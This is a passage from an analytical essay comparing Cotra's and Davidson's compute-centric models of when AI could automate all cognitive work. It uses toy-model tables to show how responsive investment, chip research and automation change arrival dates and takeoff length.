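| The largest training run takes a faster-growing share of world output | about 2 years earlier |
| Delays and bottlenecks that Cotra leaves out | later, by an amount he doesn't give |

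The second row is based on the observation that AI often does better when it has longer to think. In one OpenAI experiment, generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that by the time anyone could afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting AI. Developers could therefore stop at a smaller training run and make up the difference by giving the AI longer to think. He guesses that this lowers the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude. At Cotra's growth rates, each order of magnitude takes 2.7 years, which is consistent with his estimate of five years.

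The three speedups add up to 13 years, but the total speedup is ten. The delays in the last row explain some of the difference. Even without them, the effects wouldn't add up exactly, because each one changes how much time the others can save. Spending accounts for about 15% of the total speedup, or a year and a half.

The two-year figure omits some of the effect of spending, because a larger economy pays for larger training runs, which account for some of the six years in the first row. It also includes some time unrelated to feedback. Davidson lets a training run cost up to 1% of world output, while Cotra's limit is 1% of US output, and she could have used the higher limit in a fixed spending schedule.

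Other assumptions move the date at least as much as the feedback does. Davidson thinks a more aggressive estimate of algorithmic progress would bring it forward by two to five years. When he lowered only the median requirement, from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, his median date moved from 2043 to late 2033, a shift about as large as the whole difference between the two models.

The medians vary slightly between documents. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 instead of 2043, and puts the time from 20% to full automation at 3.6 years instead of 2.9. The *Monte Carlo analysis* on the same website matches Davidson's summary, so the 2045 figure probably comes from a different run. The 2053 median is three years later than Cotra's original. Davidson assumes that AI able to do all cognitive work needs ten times as much training computation as Cotra's transformative AI, and at her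 growth rates that alone adds 2.7 years.

### From 20% to 100% automation

Davidson also built up his estimate of takeoff (the time from 20% to full automation) in steps, which helps separate the effect of human investment from that of automation.

The analysis starts with a toy model in which people invest heavily after seeing AI demonstrations but never put the AI to work. Takeoff requires effective compute to rise by four orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 once the largest training run can't use a bigger share of the world's chips. The average is about 0.5, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

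| Version of the model | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| Toy model with human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model with added bottlenecks, still without automation | 12 years |
| Full model with automation | 5 years |
| Median across 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

The largest drop, from 12 years to five, comes from AI doing research and enlarging the economy. Investment was already rising quickly in the 12-year version. The last drop has two causes. The simulations exclude combinations of inputs that imply AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which shrinks the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. They also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

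Davidson estimates that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast overall, but the effect varies a lot between his scenarios. According to an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff in his central scenario takes 5.0 years with automation and 14.0 without (slightly more than the 12 in his summary). When full automation requires much more computation, the figures are 15.7 and 63.6 years. With conservative values for every input, they are 27.0 and 46.5 years, so automation makes takeoff only 1.7 times as fast.

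None of these steps changes investment alone. The closest test is Davidson's parameter-importance analysis, in which he moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. None of the seven inputs that most affected takeoff speed was a growth rate of investment. The compute requirement mattered most, followed by the gap between 20% and full automation. The other five describe how productive research is, how easily AI can do it, and how far thinking time can replace training.

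This is moderately good evidence that investment matters less than the other inputs. However, Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the website, calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial". Changing one input at a time also understates the effect of investment, because funders who become enthusiastic about AI would probably spend more on training runs, chip research and algorithm research together. The analysis also ranks inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff, not on arrival dates. Investors usually speed up their spending before AI reaches the 20% milestone, so faster spending could bring both milestones forward and leave the time between them almost unchanged.

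### Two budgets in a small model

A model small enough to solve by hand can isolate the training budget. It uses continuous growth rates and improves algorithms and chips by 28% a year each, whatever anyone spends. Only the budget differs:

- The fixed budget follows Cotra's schedule with a doubling time of 2.5 years. It starts at $1 billion and grows 28% a year until it reaches 1% of US GDP, which is $243 billion at the start and grows 3% a year. After that it grows with the ceiling.
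- The responsive budget is identical for ten years. Investors then wake up, and it grows at Davidson's rate of 97% until the largest run's share of the world's computation has risen tenfold, which takes 3.1 years. Growth then falls to 22%, and the ceiling is 1% of world output ($1 trillion at the start, also growing 3%).

Suppose the AI in question needs a millionfold increase in effective compute. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Under the fixed budget, effective compute grows 84% a year, so the wait is 13.8 ÷ 0.84 = 16.4 years. Under the responsive budget, the logarithm of the increase reaches 8.4 after ten years. It then rises by 1.53 a year to 13.1 during the surge, and by 0.78 a year over the remaining 0.7. The total wait is 14.0 years.

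The last column of the table keeps the responsive budget but gives it the lower US ceiling.

| Required increase in effective compute | Fixed budget | Responsive budget | Responsive budget with the US ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 11.0 years | 10.5 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 16.4 years | 14.0 years | 14.1 years |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 21.9 years | 19.9 years | 21.9 years |
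| 10 orders of magnitude | 29.7 years | 27.3 years | 29.7 years |

The responsive budget saves between five months and two and a half years, which is consistent with Davidson's estimate of about two years for spending. (With no ceiling at all, it would take 25.8 years to gain ten orders of magnitude.)

With the same ceiling, feedback makes no difference to the two longest waits. In this model the size of a training run depends only on that year's budget and technology, so it doesn't matter how quickly the budget grew to that level. By the time the AI is affordable, the fixed budget has reached, or nearly reached, the level of the budget with feedback. The 2.4 years saved at ten orders of magnitude come entirely from the higher ceiling, which a forecaster could have put into a fixed schedule.

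As long as the fixed path grows steadily, the saving is

years saved = ln(responsive budget ÷ fixed budget, when the AI arrives) ÷ g(effective compute on the fixed path)

After 14 years the responsive budget is $396 billion and the fixed one is $50 billion, a ratio of 7.9. Dividing the natural logarithm of this ratio, 2.07, by 0.84 gives the saving of two and a half years. At the recent growth rate of 275% a year, the same eightfold advantage would save only about nine months, because extra spending saves less time when everything else is improving quickly.

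This result depends on more money not speeding up research. Davidson also has funders increase spending on chip research after they wake up, and by his numbers FLOP per dollar would be improving by about 50% a year eight years later. If chip progress in the small model rises steadily from 28% to 50% a year over those eight years and then stays there, the wait for six orders of magnitude falls only from 14.0 to 13.7 years. The wait for ten falls from 27.3 to 23.7 years, which is six years less than under the fixed budget. Better chips keep their value after the budget stops growing, so spending on research matters more than spending on training runs when the AI is a long way off.

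Even six years might be optimistic. Davidson warns in a January 2023 forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that new chip researchers may need years of training before they can contribute at the cutting edge. Doubling the number of researchers would also produce less than twice the progress, because some of the work would be duplicated or hard to divide.

### Early, late and missing triggers

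The ten-year trigger was arbitrary, so the next table shows the results for other trigger times, for an AI that needs six orders of magnitude, which the fixed budget reaches in 16.4 years. In the last column, the budget grows only 20% a year before the trigger, as it does in Davidson's model when investors haven't woken up by 2030.

| Investors wake up in | Wait if the budget grows 28% beforehand | Wait if it grows 20% beforehand |
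|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 14.4 years | 14.9 years |
| Year 10 | 14.0 years | 15.0 years |
| Year 15 | 15.8 years | 16.6 years |
| Never | 16.4 years | 18.2 years |

A late increase in spending brings the arrival date forward only slightly because developers can nearly afford the AI by then. For the same reason, the responsive budget saves only five months when the requirement is four orders of magnitude away. Developers have half a year to use the extra money, and in practice they would be waiting for a data center during that time.

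More surprisingly, waking up in year 5 can save less time than waking up in year 10. The largest training run can raise its share of the world's chips tenfold only once. After that, the responsive budget grows 22% a year and the fixed one 28%, so an early lead shrinks. This result is partly an artifact of combining Davidson's growth rates with Cotra's.

An early response shortens the wait much more if there is also more room to expand, as Davidson expected there to be before 2030. If investors respond in year 5 and the share can rise a hundredfold, the wait for six orders of magnitude falls to 11.7 years. That is almost five years less than under the fixed budget, and the largest reduction that the training budget alone produces in any of these examples.

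Chip supply limits how much time the feedback saves. Davidson's growth rates are measured in chips, so they already account for slow factories, but a modeler who fits a responsive budget to spending in dollars has to correct for rising prices. If only 68% of the growth in spending became computation, as in the earlier example of a chip shortage, an eightfold larger budget would buy about four times the computation. The time saved would fall from 2.5 years to 1.7.

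The bottom right of the table shows how feedback can delay AI. A fixed schedule keeps raising the budget even when AI results are unimpressive, while a responsive budget speeds up only after results improve. With 20% growth before the trigger, AI arrives later under the responsive budget than under the fixed one if investors respond after about year 15, and almost two years later if they never respond. The delay would be longer if investors withdrew money. At these growth rates, a lasting halving of budgets delays AI by about 0.8 years.

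Whether feedback shortens or lengthens a forecast also depends on which fixed path it replaces. Cotra's schedule was cautious after 2025, so a responsive budget could easily exceed it. Extending the recent 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs, however, already assumes very enthusiastic investors, so making the budget depend on revenue or chip supply would mostly slow its growth.

The gap between useful AI and AI that can do everything also affects arrival dates, because a wider gap makes useful AI, and the investment it attracts, arrive earlier. In his January 2023 post, Davidson reports that if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows the same relationship on a graph where the curves have the same endpoint and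 AI on the "slow takeoff" curve is more capable at every earlier date.

Davidson's result that slow progress between 20% and 100% can bring AI closer holds only when useful AI comes earlier and nothing else gets worse. If takeoff is slow because companies struggle to use AI, they earn less from it, and investors have less reason to pay for the next training run. The same struggle would slow automated research.

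### The spread of dates

Feedback adds uncertainty about when investors will respond and how strongly. In the table above, a forecaster who is sure that the requirement is six orders of magnitude away gets a single arrival date with a fixed budget, 16.4 years from the start. With a responsive budget and no idea when investors will respond, the same forecaster gets a range of about 14 to 18 years.

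The effect is larger if investors respond early when AI is easy to build and late when it is hard. Suppose the requirement is six orders of magnitude in an easy case and ten in a hard one. Under the fixed budget, AI arrives after 16.4 years in the easy case and 29.7 in the hard one, a difference of 13.3 years. If the budget instead grows 20% a year until investors respond, which happens in year 10 in the easy case and never in the hard one, AI arrives after 15.0 and 30.3 years, and the difference grows to 15.3 years.

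But if investors in the hard case start spending more in year 15, the AI arrives after 27.3 years and the difference shrinks to 12.3 years. So feedback widens the range of dates only if a difficult final goal also means a long wait for impressive or profitable AI. If weaker systems succeed before then, the money they attract brings the latest dates forward.

Davidson's own comparison is an example of this narrowing:

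| FLOP for full automation, with 2020 algorithms | Gap between 20% and 100% automation | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 |

The dates span 19 years in Cotra's model and only 12 in his. He compares her transformative AI with his full automation, which is harder, so the table understates how much earlier his model's dates are. He assumes a wider gap between useful AI and full automation when full automation is harder, so useful AI arrives relatively early even in the hardest case. The narrower span reflects automated research as well as spending.

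Davidson's simulations link low compute requirements to fast investment growth, which has the opposite effect. AI arrives even sooner if it needs little compute and even later if it needs a lot. Davidson suspects that he made the links between his inputs too strong, which would make the earliest and latest dates too extreme.

The resulting range is very wide:

| Percentile | Wake-up | 20% automation | Full automation |
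|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2026.6 | 2027.7 | 2029.6 |
| 20th | 2028.7 | 2030.0 | 2032.7 |
| 50th | 2036.6 | 2038.3 | 2043.3 |
| 80th | 2055.3 | 2058.8 | 2070.3 |
| 90th | 2083.1 | 2088.2 | 2100 or later |

The website ranks each column separately, so a row doesn't describe a single simulation. Still, the interval between wake-up and full automation grows from three years at the 10th percentile to 15 at the 80th. In simulations where investors respond late, full automation also takes longer to follow, probably because these simulations tend to combine demanding requirements with slow investment growth.

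Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the compute requirement and would exist with fixed budgets too. A fairer test of the feedback's effect would be to run the same 10,000 draws twice, once with Davidson's investment rule and once with a fixed schedule that has the same average budget in each year. Any difference in spread would come from the timing of the response rather than from a larger budget.

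The median simulation has investors waking up in 2036, but big technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital by 2025. Moving the wake-up earlier in the model would remove many of the latest arrival dates, but not all, because some simulations have requirements so high that even an early surge in spending leaves the largest run far too small. In 11% of them, AI still can't do all cognitive tasks by 2100.
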